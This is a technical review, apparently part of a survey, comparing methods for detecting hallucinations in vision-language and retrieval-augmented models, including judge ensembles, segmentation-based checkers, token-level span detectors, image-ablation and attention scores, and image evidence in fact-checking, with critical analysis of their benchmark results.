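With GPT-5.2 as the final judge, OmniHallu beats the best baseline by 3.4 to 8.1 points, but the baselines use older or smaller models. With GPT-4.1 as the judge instead, OmniHallu loses its lead on both image tasks and scores slightly below UniHD, which uses the same model and a simpler process.

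Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the main comparison gives their system a stronger model, but argue that the design still has value because OmniHallu with GPT-4.1 leads on video and audio by 1.3 to 1.9 points. However, each baseline in the GPT-4.1 comparison is a single open model that checks its claims alone. OmniHallu uses that same model together with two others, and has GPT-4.1 split the claims and make the final decision. The lead could come from adding GPT-4.1, from using more models or from the design. Running self-checks and UniHD with GPT-5.2 would make the main comparison fairer, but the experiments don't include this.

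For a single set of claims, accuracy must lie between the recall for hallucinated claims and the recall for non-hallucinated ones. But OmniHallu's published accuracy is higher than both recalls on all four video and audio tasks. On video descriptions, for example, accuracy is 77.02% and the recalls are 75.42% and 76.92%. The figures may be averages over separate groups of samples, or some may be wrong, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

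In OmniHallu's ablations, removing claim splitting lowered macro-F1 by 6.6 to 7.9 points, and removing voting by several experts lowered it by 4.5 to 5.3 points. On image descriptions, the system scored 77.62 with one expert, 80.54 with two and 82.95 with three. With one expert, OmniHallu did worse than UniHD, even with GPT-5.2 as its judge.

The experts' ability mattered more than either of these parts. With three small experts, OmniHallu scored 62.54 on one of the video tasks and 59.25 on the other. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 70.12 and 68.44 by checking the claims on its own.

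Adding experts takes more computation and produces more readings of the same image, but it doesn't add a second source, and the experts' errors may be correlated. The benchmark makes this more likely because, for each of images, videos and audio, three of the four models that wrote the descriptions also serve as experts. A model that mistook a lorry for a bus when describing a picture may well make the same mistake when checking the description.

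### What the checks cost

More experts and a stronger judge also make each check slower and more expensive. Yang and colleagues estimate these averages per sample:

| Method | Model calls | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check with GPT-4.1 | 1 | 3 seconds | $0.02 |
| UniHD, images only | 4–6 | 12 seconds | $0.08 |
| OmniHallu | 5–8 | 15 seconds | $0.12 |
| OmniHallu with a trained filter | 1.7–2.8 | 6 seconds | $0.05 |

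The filter, a small verifier based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, labels a claim as supported or unsupported, or abstains. If its confidence is above 0.85, the system accepts the label and skips the experts. Only 34.2% of samples go on to the full process.

During training, Yang and colleagues rewarded the verifier for matching the human labels and for agreeing with the experts, and penalized it for being overconfident when the experts disagreed. Removing the reward for agreeing with the experts lowered macro-F1 from 78.94 to 71.55, while removing the reward for matching the human labels lowered it to 74.21. The verifier depends heavily on imitating the experts, so it has probably learned some of their mistakes.

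The filtered system has a macro-F1 of 80.52, which Yang and colleagues describe as a minimal loss compared with the full system. This is hard to confirm because the table with the verifier's results doesn't say which tasks it averages. The full system averages 77.5 over all six tasks, so if the table covered all of them, the filtered system would score higher than the full one, and so would the small verifier alone, at 78.94. The full system averages 82.4 on the two image tasks, which fits the claim of a small loss much better. The verifier is also a vision-language model, so its results may leave out audio. Yang and colleagues trained and tested it on separate parts of the benchmark, and the test part contains only 3,000 samples. Without results for each task, the size of the accuracy loss is less clear than the savings.

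### Outlining what a description refers to

A detector can also check a description by trying to locate what it describes in the image. If a model writes about "the grey stone tower at the left end of the bridge", the detector tries to outline that tower in the photograph. If nothing fits, the description is probably wrong.

*Seeing is Believing* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents VBackChecker, a detector built on this principle. It combines a 7-billion-parameter language model that accepts images with SAM, a model that outlines objects. For each description, the language model produces one of two markers. A "segment" marker means the description fits, and SAM's decoder then outlines the object pixel by pixel. A "reject" marker means something is wrong, and the language model then explains the error.

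Earlier models could also outline objects and reject some descriptions, but they were not sensitive enough to detail. In an example from Guo and colleagues, an image shows a person in black near a white wall. When asked for the person in white, an earlier model called GSVA outlined the person in black. It had matched "person" and "white" without checking whether the person was wearing white.

VBackChecker's training data contains 30,000 images with 300,000 accurate descriptions and 500,000 false ones. Language models wrote detailed descriptions and then altered them to produce the false ones, for instance by changing a colour or adding an object. About a third of the accurate descriptions came with an outline of the object they described.

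They also changed how much each word counts in training. A language model normally learns by minimising the same kind of error for every token, so a wrong marker would count no more than a wrong "the". Guo and colleagues give each token tᵢ a weight αᵢ:

L = −Σ αᵢ log P(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

The two markers have a weight greater than 1, and everything else has a weight of 1. Without the extra weight, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 59.3%. Training without the outlines lowered it to 57.3%, which suggests that learning to locate objects also makes the model better at rejecting false descriptions.

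These results come from R²-HalBench, a set of 3,000 descriptions that Guo and colleagues collected from 18 models. Annotators found hallucinations in a little under half of the descriptions.

| Detector | Accuracy | Hallucinations flagged | Sound descriptions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 63.9% | 31.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o, with an explanation | 68.3% | 53.8% | 81.6% |
| VBackChecker | 62.5% | 64.1% | 60.9% |
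| FaithScore | 59.3% | 75.3% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, verdict only | 48.5% | 83.2% | 16.5% |

FaithScore is an older method that splits a description into small facts and asks a vision-language model about each one. Guessing would be about 50% accurate, so none of these detectors is very reliable. Guo and colleagues write that VBackChecker rivals GPT-4o, and its accuracy is within 1.4 points of GPT-4o's when GPT-4o gives only a verdict. When GPT-4o also explains its verdicts, it is 5.8 points more accurate than VBackChecker. The second comparison is fairer because VBackChecker explains its rejections too. VBackChecker flags more of the hallucinations than GPT-4o does in either setting, but it also rejects 39% of the correct descriptions.

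Getting this close is impressive for a 7-billion-parameter model, especially as the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B did no better than guessing. The outline also helps users check the verdict, since they can easily see if VBackChecker has outlined a lamp post instead of a tower. But an outline can't confirm every detail. It would look the same whether the tower was stone or concrete. Some claims, such as "the street is empty", describe nothing that a detector could outline.

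### Marking the wrong words

VBackChecker judges each description as a whole and doesn't identify which words are wrong. An editor would want that information, since some of the descriptions in the test are more than 50 words long.

Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx (2024), in *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data*, trained vision-language models to label every token of an answer as hallucinated or not. They scored the results by how well the predicted spans overlapped with those that human annotators had marked:

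overlap = tokens in both spans / tokens in either span

A predicted span needs the right label and an overlap of at least 0.5 to count as correct. Suppose a model writes that a bridge has "three stone towers" but the photograph shows two, so only the word "three" is wrong. If the detector marks all three words, the overlap is about a third and the prediction counts as a mistake, even though the marked span includes the error.

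Human annotations of this kind are expensive, so Whitehead and colleagues made artificial ones for a first round of training. They started with 121,000 samples in which phrases in the text were linked to parts of an image. They deleted some of these phrases and had T5, a language model that can't see images, fill the gaps. T5 might turn "a man holding a red umbrella" into "a man holding a newspaper", which reads well but doesn't match the picture. Occasionally it wrote a vaguer phrase that was still true, so some of the artificial labels were wrong.

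With 500 human-annotated samples, a first round of training on artificial errors raised macro-F1 for LLaVA-1.6 13B from 17.98% to 25.30%. The benefit shrank as human annotations were added, and the published differences imply that with 10,000 samples the model reached 31.52% with or without the first round. Artificial errors can therefore replace some human labels, but they didn't raise the level this model could reach.

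Deleting random stretches of text instead of phrases linked to the image gave worse results at every training set size. With 10,000 human-annotated samples, it was worse than using no artificial data. Deleting the image-linked phrases but filling the gaps with random ones also hurt results, mainly when there were few human labels. Artificial errors apparently have to concern something visible and sound plausible to be useful.

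The best models reached only about 33% on this task, but when the researchers gave the detectors the spans and asked only for a label, F1 was 81.63%. So most of the difficulty is in finding where an error starts and ends. The annotations also sometimes differ in trivial ways, such as whether a span includes a punctuation mark.

*ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025) finds and corrects errors in two steps. A first model lists the words it identifies as wrong and gives each an error type, such as object, number or relation. A simple program then marks those words in the original text, because language models tend to change other words when they copy a text and add marks to it. A second model checks each marked word in context and either keeps or replaces it.

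Both models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-72B that Wada and colleagues trained for the task. For some of the training data, another language model, o3-mini, inserted related errors into correct descriptions. For example, a description may mention apples that aren't in the picture and then give their colour and position, which are also wrong.

ZINA had an F1 of 45.15 on 400 descriptions, compared with 29.37 for GPT-4o. The supplement to *ZINA* makes it possible to separate the effect of training from that of the two steps, because it reports F1 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B in all four combinations:

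| | Without extra training | With extra training |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 21.31 | 24.00 |
| Two steps | 35.21 | 45.15 |

Splitting the work into two steps added about 14 points without any training. Training added little to the one-step version but 10 points to the two-step version. Here the comparison favours the two-step design, although the second step also takes more computation. The design isn't a general solution, since it raised GPT-4o's score only to 31.78 and lowered the scores of some other models.

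ZINA receives a human-written description of each image along with the image itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the image. These reference descriptions average 144 words and cover nearly everything in the image, so a model can find many errors by comparing one text with another. Removing the image is one way to measure whether a model uses it. When Wada and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, keeping the reference description, F1 fell only from 29.37 to 27.02 in the one-step version. It fell from 31.78 to 21.90 in the two-step version, so the image mattered more there.

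The paper doesn't report the same test for ZINA, or a test without the reference. ZINA's score of 45.15 therefore measures how well it finds errors when it is given a careful human description of the image. Someone checking a new photograph won't have that description, and would have little need for the model's if they did.

ZINA also did well on MHaluBench's image-to-text outputs, where its segment-level macro-F1 was 85.80, compared with 81.71 for UniHD with GPT-4V. Its published claim-level score is 83.07, but that row of the table seems to be misaligned, because 83.07 matches the F1 for non-hallucinated claims alone. Averaging it with the F1 of 87.15 for hallucinated claims gives a macro-F1 of 85.1, compared with UniHD's 81.63. As with OmniHallu, some of the gain may come from the underlying model, because ZINA uses a newer model trained for this task, while UniHD used GPT-4V without further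 training.

### Which models made the mistakes

A detector's score also depends on which models produced the errors in its test set. MHaluBench contains text from mPLUG, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, all open models from 2023, and images from DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. The outputs in ZINA's test came from twelve models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL. R²-HalBench covers 18 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5.

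Of these papers, OmniHallu has the most recent outputs. Its image descriptions come from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models. Its video and audio descriptions all come from open models, several with only about 7 billion parameters. None of the papers tests a detector on outputs from the leading models of late 2026.

A checker's scores on one model's outputs may not carry over to another's. On R²-HalBench, VBackChecker's accuracy was 73.7% on descriptions from Fuyu-8B, a small model, but 56.2% on those from Gemini 1.5 Pro and 54.1% on those from GPT-4o. If each model contributed about the same number of descriptions, the standard error is around 4 points, so the result for GPT-4o is hardly distinguishable from guessing. Factors other than the describing model's strength also matter, since accuracy was 63.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 46.2% for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

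Developers could run an existing detector on newer models, but they would still need people to label some of the outputs. Chen and colleagues used UniHD to compare how often different models hallucinate, and GPT-4V had the lowest rate in most of their tests. The version of UniHD they used was also based on GPT-4V, so it may have missed mistakes that GPT-4V tends to make.

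## Measuring whether the model used the sources it was given

A detector can measure how much a claim depended on the image, document or graph in the model's input, instead of asking a checker to judge the claim. It can do this by changing the source and running the model again, or by reading the model's attention and activations. A claim the model would have written without the source may come from a learned pattern, such as mentioning wheels whenever a car comes up.

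### Removing the image

Suppose a model describes a photograph as "a red car with large wheels". To measure how much each word depended on the photograph, a detector can:

- record the probability that the model gave each token when it wrote the answer
- remove or distort the image, but keep the question and the answer
- have the model compute the probability of the same tokens again, without writing anything new
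- take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities

log ratio = ln [P(token | image, question, earlier words) / P(token | question, earlier words)]

In this invented example, the image has a large effect on the colour and almost none on the wheels:

| Word | With the image | Without the image | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| wheels | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

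The second pass still includes the earlier words of the answer, which can hide the effect of the image. If the description later mentions "the red bonnet", the model will assign "red" a high probability even without the photograph, because the colour is already in the text. A low ratio is therefore more informative at the first mention of a detail than at later ones.

A high ratio doesn't make a word correct, and a low one doesn't make it wrong:

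| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the image | It recognises red paint | It mistakes orange paint for red |
| The model ignored the image | It assumes four wheels, and the car has four | It assumes four wheels, but the car has three |

The log ratio helps to show whether the model used the image, but a hallucination detector has to determine whether the claim is faithful to it. If the photograph shows four wheels, a claim that there are four is faithful and true even if the model did not use the photograph. Measuring use therefore helps to find hallucinations only if ignored images lead to errors more often than misread ones do.

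### Blurring the image and rewording the question

A gentler test changes the input without changing the right answer. *VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) blurs the image to five different degrees and has a small language model reword the question five times. The vision-language model answers each of the five image-question pairs, and the detector flags the original answer if the semantic entropy of these five answers is above 1. With natural logarithms, this happens only when no three of the five agree.

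VL-Uncertainty compares its method with ordinary semantic entropy and with GAVIE, which uses another vision-language model to score the answer. Across ten models and four sets of questions, its method was the most accurate of the three in all 40 combinations of model and question set. On MM-Vet, a set of 218 open questions, it beat semantic entropy by 0.9 to 11.0 percentage points.

These are accuracies at a fixed threshold, not AUCs, so they also depend on how often each model is right. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a detector that never flags anything is 90% accurate. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, all three methods scored between 89% and 92% for the largest InternVL2 model.

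In an ablation on MM-Vet, accuracy was 72.5% with neither change, 77.1% with blurring, 74.3% with rewording and 82.1% with both. Using both therefore raised accuracy by more than the two separate gains combined. But Zhang and colleagues compared settings on the same 218 questions, and accuracy was sensitive to the choice of settings. Other degrees of blur gave 74% to 76%, and a larger rewording model gave 73%. Choosing the best settings on the test questions probably inflated the 82.1% somewhat, although the same settings also helped with other models and datasets.

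VL-Uncertainty measures whether answers are stable, not whether they depend on the image. A model that ignores the image will usually give the same answer however blurred the image is, and the method will treat this stability as a sign that the answer is sound.

### Contrasting a clear image with a noisy one

Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering*, try to give the image more weight. Their method, VASE, collects ten answers to slightly altered versions of a medical image, for instance with a small rotation or a change in brightness. It collects another set of answers after adding noise to the image. It then groups all the answers by meaning and contrasts the probability of each group c under the two conditions:

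contrast(c) = softmax[(1 + α) P(c | image) − α P(c | noisy image)]

Softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1, and α is set to 1. VASE is the entropy of these probabilities, so a high score suggests a hallucination.

Suppose a question asks which part of a lung has collapsed, and the model's answers to the clear image are split evenly between "right lower lobe" and "left lower lobe". If the split is the same with the noisy image, VASE is 0.69. If every answer to the noisy image is "left lower lobe", VASE falls to 0.58, because something in the clear image evidently led the model to answer "right lower lobe" half the time.

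The formula does less well with a model that is confident and ignores the image. If the model answers "right lower lobe" every time, for both clean and noisy images, there is only one group of answers and VASE is 0, the lowest possible score. If the model instead switches to "left lower lobe" for every noisy image, VASE is 0.19, so the answer that depended on the image is scored as slightly more suspicious.

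Liao and colleagues compared VASE with seven baselines: four based on token probability or entropy, agreement with other models, agreement between repeated answers (RadFlag) and semantic entropy. The last two were the strongest. The table gives AUC on open questions for two medical models:

| Model and questions | RadFlag | Semantic entropy | VASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, MIMIC-Diff-VQA | 0.858 | 0.865 | 0.878 |
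| CheXagent, VQA-RAD | 0.748 | 0.730 | 0.765 |
| LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-Diff-VQA | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.759 |
| LLaVA-Med, VQA-RAD | 0.612 | 0.636 | 0.667 |

The gains are largest on VQA-RAD, but that set has only 200 open questions, so the standard error of a single AUC is about 0.03. The gains of around 0.01 on MIMIC-Diff-VQA are more reliable because that set has 12,143 questions. VASE needs twice as many answers as semantic entropy, and the experiments don't test semantic entropy with 20 answers, so extra sampling could explain part of the gain.

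In the ablation with CheXagent, the slight alterations alone lowered AUC from 0.865 to 0.863, while the contrast with the noisy image alone raised it to 0.874. The contrast therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

### How much the image effect adds

Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain*, remove the image completely. They add up the log ratios of all the tokens to get G, then divide its absolute value by the number of tokens L:

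E = |G| / L

If "red" and "wheels" were the whole answer, G would be 1.12 and E would be 0.56. Their detector, CEBaG, multiplies this image effect by a measure of uncertainty:

score = σ × (1 + E)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the tokens' log-probabilities with the image present. It is high when the model assigns high probability to some of these tokens and low probability to others.

The method needs one written answer and two scoring passes, far less computation than VASE. Asadi and colleagues tested it with four medical models on three sets of questions. They counted the open questions in VQA-RAD as a separate test as well, which makes 16 tests. The table gives the mean AUC:

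| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.513 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.574 |
| RadFlag | 0.578 |
| VASE | 0.596 |
| Image effect alone (E) | 0.590 |
| Uneven confidence alone (σ) | 0.670 |
| CEBaG (both) | 0.679 |

CEBaG leads VASE by 0.08, but nearly all of that lead comes from σ, which doesn't require removing the image. Adding the image effect raises the mean by only 0.009. The addition helps in more than half of the tests and slightly hurts in most of the others.

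Part of σ's success may come from the length of the answers. An answer of one token has a σ of 0 however unsure the model was, so it gets the lowest score. The labels come from GREEN, a model that compares each answer with a reference and counts matching findings and errors. An answer with any error is labeled a hallucination, so longer answers are more likely to get that label. A baseline that used only answer length would show how much this matters, but the comparison doesn't include one.

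The direction of the image effect is also surprising. Asadi and colleagues write that hallucinated answers are only weakly sensitive to the image, yet their formula gives a higher score when the image has a larger effect. If the ablation used E in the same direction, its AUC of 0.590 means answers that changed more were somewhat more likely to be wrong.

This may be because many easy questions have predictable answers. A model can often guess the type of scan from the wording of the question, so its answer is usually right and hardly depends on the image. A question about a small lesion forces the model to rely on the image, which it may misread.

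The relationship varies between tests. When the researchers used the test labels to choose the best weight, positive or negative, for the image effect in each test, mean AUC rose to 0.719. The best weights ranged from −5 to 2.75, and no single weight recovered a quarter of the improvement. A developer therefore can't assume that a large image effect in a new model is a good or bad sign.

The choice between removing and distorting the image is also unsettled. Asadi and colleagues found that log-probabilities computed with the real image had correlations of 0.938 to 0.999 with those computed with an altered image, and 0.777 to 0.975 with those computed with no image. They conclude that VASE's noise changes too little. But the alterations they list (rotation, cropping and blur) resemble VASE's slight alterations more than the noise it uses for the contrast.

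### Does attention show what the model used?

A detector can read attention weights, which measure how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, without running the model again. But a large weight doesn't prove that part of the input influenced the output, since later layers may not use the information that attention brought in.

A detector can test how much an image influences a model's answers by hiding the parts that receive the most attention and observing how the answers change. *VIHD* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this in medical models. It selects the block of consecutive layers, half of the model's total, with the most attention to the image. In those layers, it hides the 10% of image tokens with the highest attention each time the model generates a word. It collects ten normal answers and ten with parts of the image hidden. If the two sets are very similar, it averages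 them. Otherwise, it contrasts them as VASE does.

Hiding the most-attended parts gave the detector an AUC 0.074 higher on VQA-RAD than hiding random parts, and hiding the least-attended parts had little effect. This suggests that attention tracks influence to some extent. The evidence is indirect because the comparison measures how well the detector found hallucinations, not how often each kind of masking changed an answer.

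The full method took about as long per question as VASE and beat it by an average of 0.086 AUC with one medical model, Hulu-4B, and 0.032 with another, Lingshu-7B. Like VASE, it gives its lowest score when a model repeats a single answer whether or not the image is intact, and so treats that answer as reliable. Chen and colleagues defend this because general questions, such as the type of scan, can still be answered when the image loses some detail, but the method will also treat a confident guess as reliable if the model keeps repeating it.

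### Documents or stored knowledge

In retrieval-augmented generation, a model may have the right document in its input and still answer from what it learned in training. ReDeEP, a detector from 2024, looks inside the model to try to tell whether an answer draws on the document or on training. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea behind ReDeEP.

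Each layer of a language model consists mainly of attention heads and a feed-forward network. The attention heads carry information to each token from earlier ones, including those in the retrieved documents, and some heads specialise in copying. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately and tends to link familiar patterns with continuations that were common in the training data. ReDeEP treats the attention heads as the main route for information from documents and the feed-forward networks as the main store of learned knowledge.

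Suppose a retrieved article says that a bridge opened in 1931, but the model learned 1930 in training. If the feed-forward networks strongly affect the choice of year while the attention heads bring in little from the article, the model is likely to write 1930. The research on ReDeEP found that hallucinations often follow this pattern, in which the model relies too much on stored knowledge and too little on the documents. A later method, SEReDeEP, adds semantic entropy.

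The separation is only approximate. Feed-forward networks also process the information that attention heads copy in, so strong activity there doesn't always mean that the model isn't using the document. Reliance on stored knowledge suggests that the output may be unfaithful to the document, but the output may still be factually correct.

### Attention and alignment in a graph

Li and colleagues applied a similar idea to knowledge graphs. They gave language models questions about films together with 20 triples written out as text. For a question about when *Conspiracy* came out, the relevant triple is (Conspiracy, release_year, 2001). They then computed two scores.

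The path reliance degree (PRD) compares attention to two parts of the input. One part is the shortest path in the graph between the question and the answer, and the other is everything else:

PRD = average of (attention to the path − attention to everything else)

The average covers all layers, attention heads and answer tokens. If 85% of the attention goes to the path, PRD is 0.70.

The semantic alignment score (SAS) measures whether the model's internal representation of the answer resembles the graph. For each answer token, it takes the hidden vector h from a layer near the output and finds the most similar triple vector g among the path and its neighbours:

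SAS = average of max cos(h, g)

Across 5,000 answers from Llama-2-7B, hallucinated answers had lower SAS than truthful ones by 0.60 standard deviations, and higher PRD by only 0.18. Splitting the answers at the median of each score gives these hallucination rates:

| | Low SAS | High SAS |
|---|---|---|
| Low PRD | 22.2% | 5.0% |
| High PRD | 10.9% | 9.5% |

Li and colleagues interpret high PRD as a sign that the model relies too much on a shortcut. That fits the answers with high SAS, but among answers with low SAS, those with high PRD had half as many hallucinations as those with low PRD. The questions need only one step in the graph, so the shortest path usually contains the answer, and the model is often right to concentrate on it.

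Their detector, GGA, feeds both scores into a set of decision trees along with surface features such as the answer's length, repeated words and number of commas. The six baselines are perplexity, average token confidence, maximum token probability, and three comparisons between the question and the answer: BERTScore, embedding divergence and a test for contradiction. GGA had an AUC of 0.834 for Llama-2-7B and 0.853 for Qwen2.5-7B. The ablation, which has slightly different figures for the full detector, shows where this comes from:

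| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PRD | 0.550 | 0.507 |
| SAS | 0.632 | 0.633 |
| PRD and SAS | 0.657 | 0.673 |
| PRD, SAS and surface features | 0.833 | 0.851 |
| Best of the six baselines | 0.691 | 0.504 |

The surface features add about 0.18, a larger gain than PRD and SAS together achieve over random guessing. For Llama-2-7B, the two internal scores do worse than embedding divergence, which doesn't use the graph. The experiments don't include a detector with only the surface features, so it isn't clear how much PRD and SAS contribute to the final result.

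The training labels may lead the detector to rely on surface features such as answer length. Li and colleagues labelled answers by exact match, which compares an answer's wording with the reference after removing details such as punctuation. A correct answer with extra words can fail this test, so length could help the detector predict failures without detecting any false claim. For their analysis of the 5,000 answers, they also accepted partial matches.

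A more serious problem for practical use is that the researchers built each path from the correct answer. This guarantees that the model received the evidence it needed, which is useful for studying why it fails. But a detector can't compute the scores this way for a new question, because the correct answer isn't available. SAS may also get some of its signal from the correct answer, since it compares the model's output with triples chosen around that answer.

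### Other models and access to their workings

Results on one model are a poor guide to results on another. VASE beat semantic entropy in 11 of the 16 tests by Asadi and colleagues, with a mean lead of 0.022. On the full VQA-RAD test, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.775 for CheXagent and 0.495 for Hulu-4B. PRD was slightly better than guessing for Llama-2-7B and useless for Qwen2.5-7B. None of these studies trains a detector on one model and tests it on another without retraining, so they don't show whether a learned detector would transfer.

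The methods also need different levels of access to the model. VL-Uncertainty works with a closed model because it only compares answers. CEBaG needs the probability of a fixed answer with and without the image, which many commercial services don't provide. VIHD changes the model's computation, and PRD and SAS require its attention weights and hidden vectors.

One way around this is to run another model's output through an open model. In *Deloitte (Drocks) at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Chandler, Abburi and colleagues (2025) fed questions, web search results and various models' answers to Llama-3.2 models with 1 or 3 billion parameters. A small classifier used the Llama model's activations to label each token as hallucinated or not. With only 507 labelled training examples, the system finished in the top ten in 13 of 14 languages and came first in French. Adding the search results slightly improved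 the scores in 12 languages.

This approach can find errors without access to the model that made them. But the activations come from the model that reads the answer, so they can't show whether the model that wrote it used its source. For a closed model, a developer would have to test that by repeating the question with the source removed.

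## Adding images to textual evidence

Hallucination detectors mostly check a language model's text against other text. Suppose a model writes, without having seen any picture, that the fictional Aldermere Bridge has two towers and opened in 1931. A detector has already found an article about the bridge, and its developers must decide whether it should also search for photographs. Studies of fact-checking and of answering questions about documents are relevant to this decision, but most of them change something else along with the images.

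### A fair test of a photograph

A fair test changes only the photograph. One judge model checks the same claims against the same article three times:

- with the article alone
- with the article and a photograph of the bridge
- with the article and an unrelated photograph

The unrelated photograph is a control, because any image makes the input longer and may make the judge more cautious or more trusting, regardless of what it shows. Photographs can affect people's judgment in a similar way. *DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2012 psychology paper on photographs that make statements seem truer without proving them.

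In an invented example with 500 claims, adding an image changes these verdicts:

| Added to the article | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the bridge | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Unrelated photograph | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The relevant photograph raises accuracy by 20/500 = 4 percentage points and an unrelated one raises it by 0.8 points, so about 3.2 points come from what the relevant photograph shows. Testing the same claims each time also makes the result more precise, because only the changed verdicts add uncertainty. The standard error of the net gain is roughly √(30 + 10) ≈ 6 claims, or 1.3 points. It would be more than twice as large with two separate sets of 500 claims.

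A fourth run could replace the photograph with a sentence such as "The bridge has two towers." If the sentence helps as much as the photograph, the gain comes from the added information, which a better text search might have found. The test should also include claims that the photograph doesn't cover, such as the year the bridge opened, since adding an image could turn correct verdicts into wrong ones.

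The search for images has to leave the text unchanged. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Beyond Context*, a survey of retrieval from documents, describe two common ways to search text and images together. One gives each page a weighted score:

score = λ × image similarity + (1 − λ) × text similarity

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and it can be higher for pages whose text is hard to read. If the system keeps only the ten best pages, adding the image score can change which pages it keeps and therefore which text the judge reads. The other way is to run the two searches separately and keep the results of both. This suits the test better because the text results stay the same.

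Finally, the claims should come from language models. People made most of the claims in the fact-checking datasets below, so the results apply to language-model outputs only by analogy. A person who shares an old photograph as new makes a different kind of error from a model that gets a traffic count wrong.

### Claims that come with a picture

*AVerImaTeC* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,297 claims with images, collected from fact-checking articles. One claim was that a photograph showed Kamala Harris with her parents. Refuting it requires both the year the photograph was taken, 2016, and the year her mother died, 2009.

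In this example, as in most of the dataset, the image is part of the claim and the evidence about it is text. Annotators broke each fact-check into questions and answers, and 62.5% of the questions concerned an image, but only 1.6% of the answers were images. The annotators often used a reverse image search, which finds web pages that contain a given picture. Those pages can give the date, place and names that the picture lacks.

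The dataset can't show how often a fact-check needs images, because Cao and colleagues kept only claims whose fact-checkers had used the image. They also left out manipulated images.

The baseline systems had trouble finding evidence. A verdict scored only if the system had found enough of the annotators' evidence, and the best baseline reached 17% in the main comparison. When given the annotators' evidence, the system based on Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 82%, only 4 points better than always answering "refuted", since 78% of the test claims are refuted.

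Some evidence was missing because models examined the picture when its history mattered more. One pair of Qwen models tried to answer 30% of its questions from the images alone. Examining a photograph can show how many people are in it, but can't reliably show when it was taken. Reverse image search also found no web page from before the claim's date for about 13% of the images.

### A competition won with text evidence

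*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that used the same dataset. The winning team, HUMANE, submitted only text as evidence and scored 54.55% on the 352 test claims. The next team, ADA-AGGR, also retrieved images and scored 53.69%, a difference of three claims.

The comparison between HUMANE and ADA-AGGR was not controlled, because HUMANE used Gemini 2.5 Pro and ADA-AGGR used the newer Gemini 3 Pro. HUMANE also downloaded web pages again with better software, which gave it 24.4% more text about the claims and 15.7% more about their images. Since HUMANE's model still received the image in each claim, the result shows that a system can do well without additional images as evidence, but not that it could ignore the claim's own image.

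*Selective Multimodal Retrieval for Automated Verification of Image–Text Claims* (Tsoneva, Feig and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came fourth. The system separated questions about text from questions about images, searched differently for each, and based its verdicts on text evidence alone.

Two other results support using images. ADA-AGGR and another team, REVEAL, each got better results with a search model that handles both text and images. But ADA-AGGR's search model also helped choose text about the claims' images, so some of its gain may have come from better text.

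Automatic scoring can favour unnecessary images. The scorer compared each team's evidence with the annotators' evidence, which sometimes included the claim's image. When people rated HUMANE's evidence, they often considered the text sufficient without the image. For HUMANE, the automatic scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with human ratings of how completely the evidence covered the reference, compared with 0.575 for REVEAL.

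### DEFAME without its images

DEFAME is a fact-checking system that Braun and colleagues built around GPT-4o. The model plans a search, summarizes the results in a report that can contain text and images, reasons about them and gives a verdict. If it lacks information, it searches again, for up to three rounds in total. Its four tools are web search, image search, reverse image search and a program that estimates the country where a photograph was taken.

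Braun and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested it on three datasets with different mixes of text and images:

- MOCHEG contains text claims whose evidence includes both text and images. It has 15,601 claims in total, according to Cao and colleagues, who note that some of its evidence dates from after the claims.
- VERITE contains 1,001 pairs of images and captions.
- ClaimReview2024+ contains 300 claims, of which 140 have images. Fact-checkers reviewed all of them after GPT-4o's training data ended.

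MOCHEG's task is the closest to checking a language model's text answer. The table gives accuracy, which for VERITE is measured on telling true pairs from false ones.

| Version | MOCHEG | VERITE | ClaimReview2024+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without tools | 53.7% | 78.7% | 35.2% |
| Full DEFAME | 59.2% | 83.9% | 69.7% |
| Retrieved images withheld from later stages | 56.1% | 82.0% | 65.7% |
| No image search | 57.8% | 81.4% | 63.7% |
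| No reverse image search | 58.2% | 73.7% | 64.0% |
| No web search | 42.0% | 81.8% | 59.7% |

The third row comes closest to the fair test. This version could retrieve images but couldn't pass them to the stages that reason and give a verdict. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points on MOCHEG, 1.9 on VERITE and 4.0 on ClaimReview2024+. Over three runs, the full system's accuracy on these datasets had standard deviations of 0.4, 0.5 and 2.5 points. The drops on MOCHEG and VERITE are well outside the normal variation between runs, but the drop on the much smaller ClaimReview2024+ is less certain.

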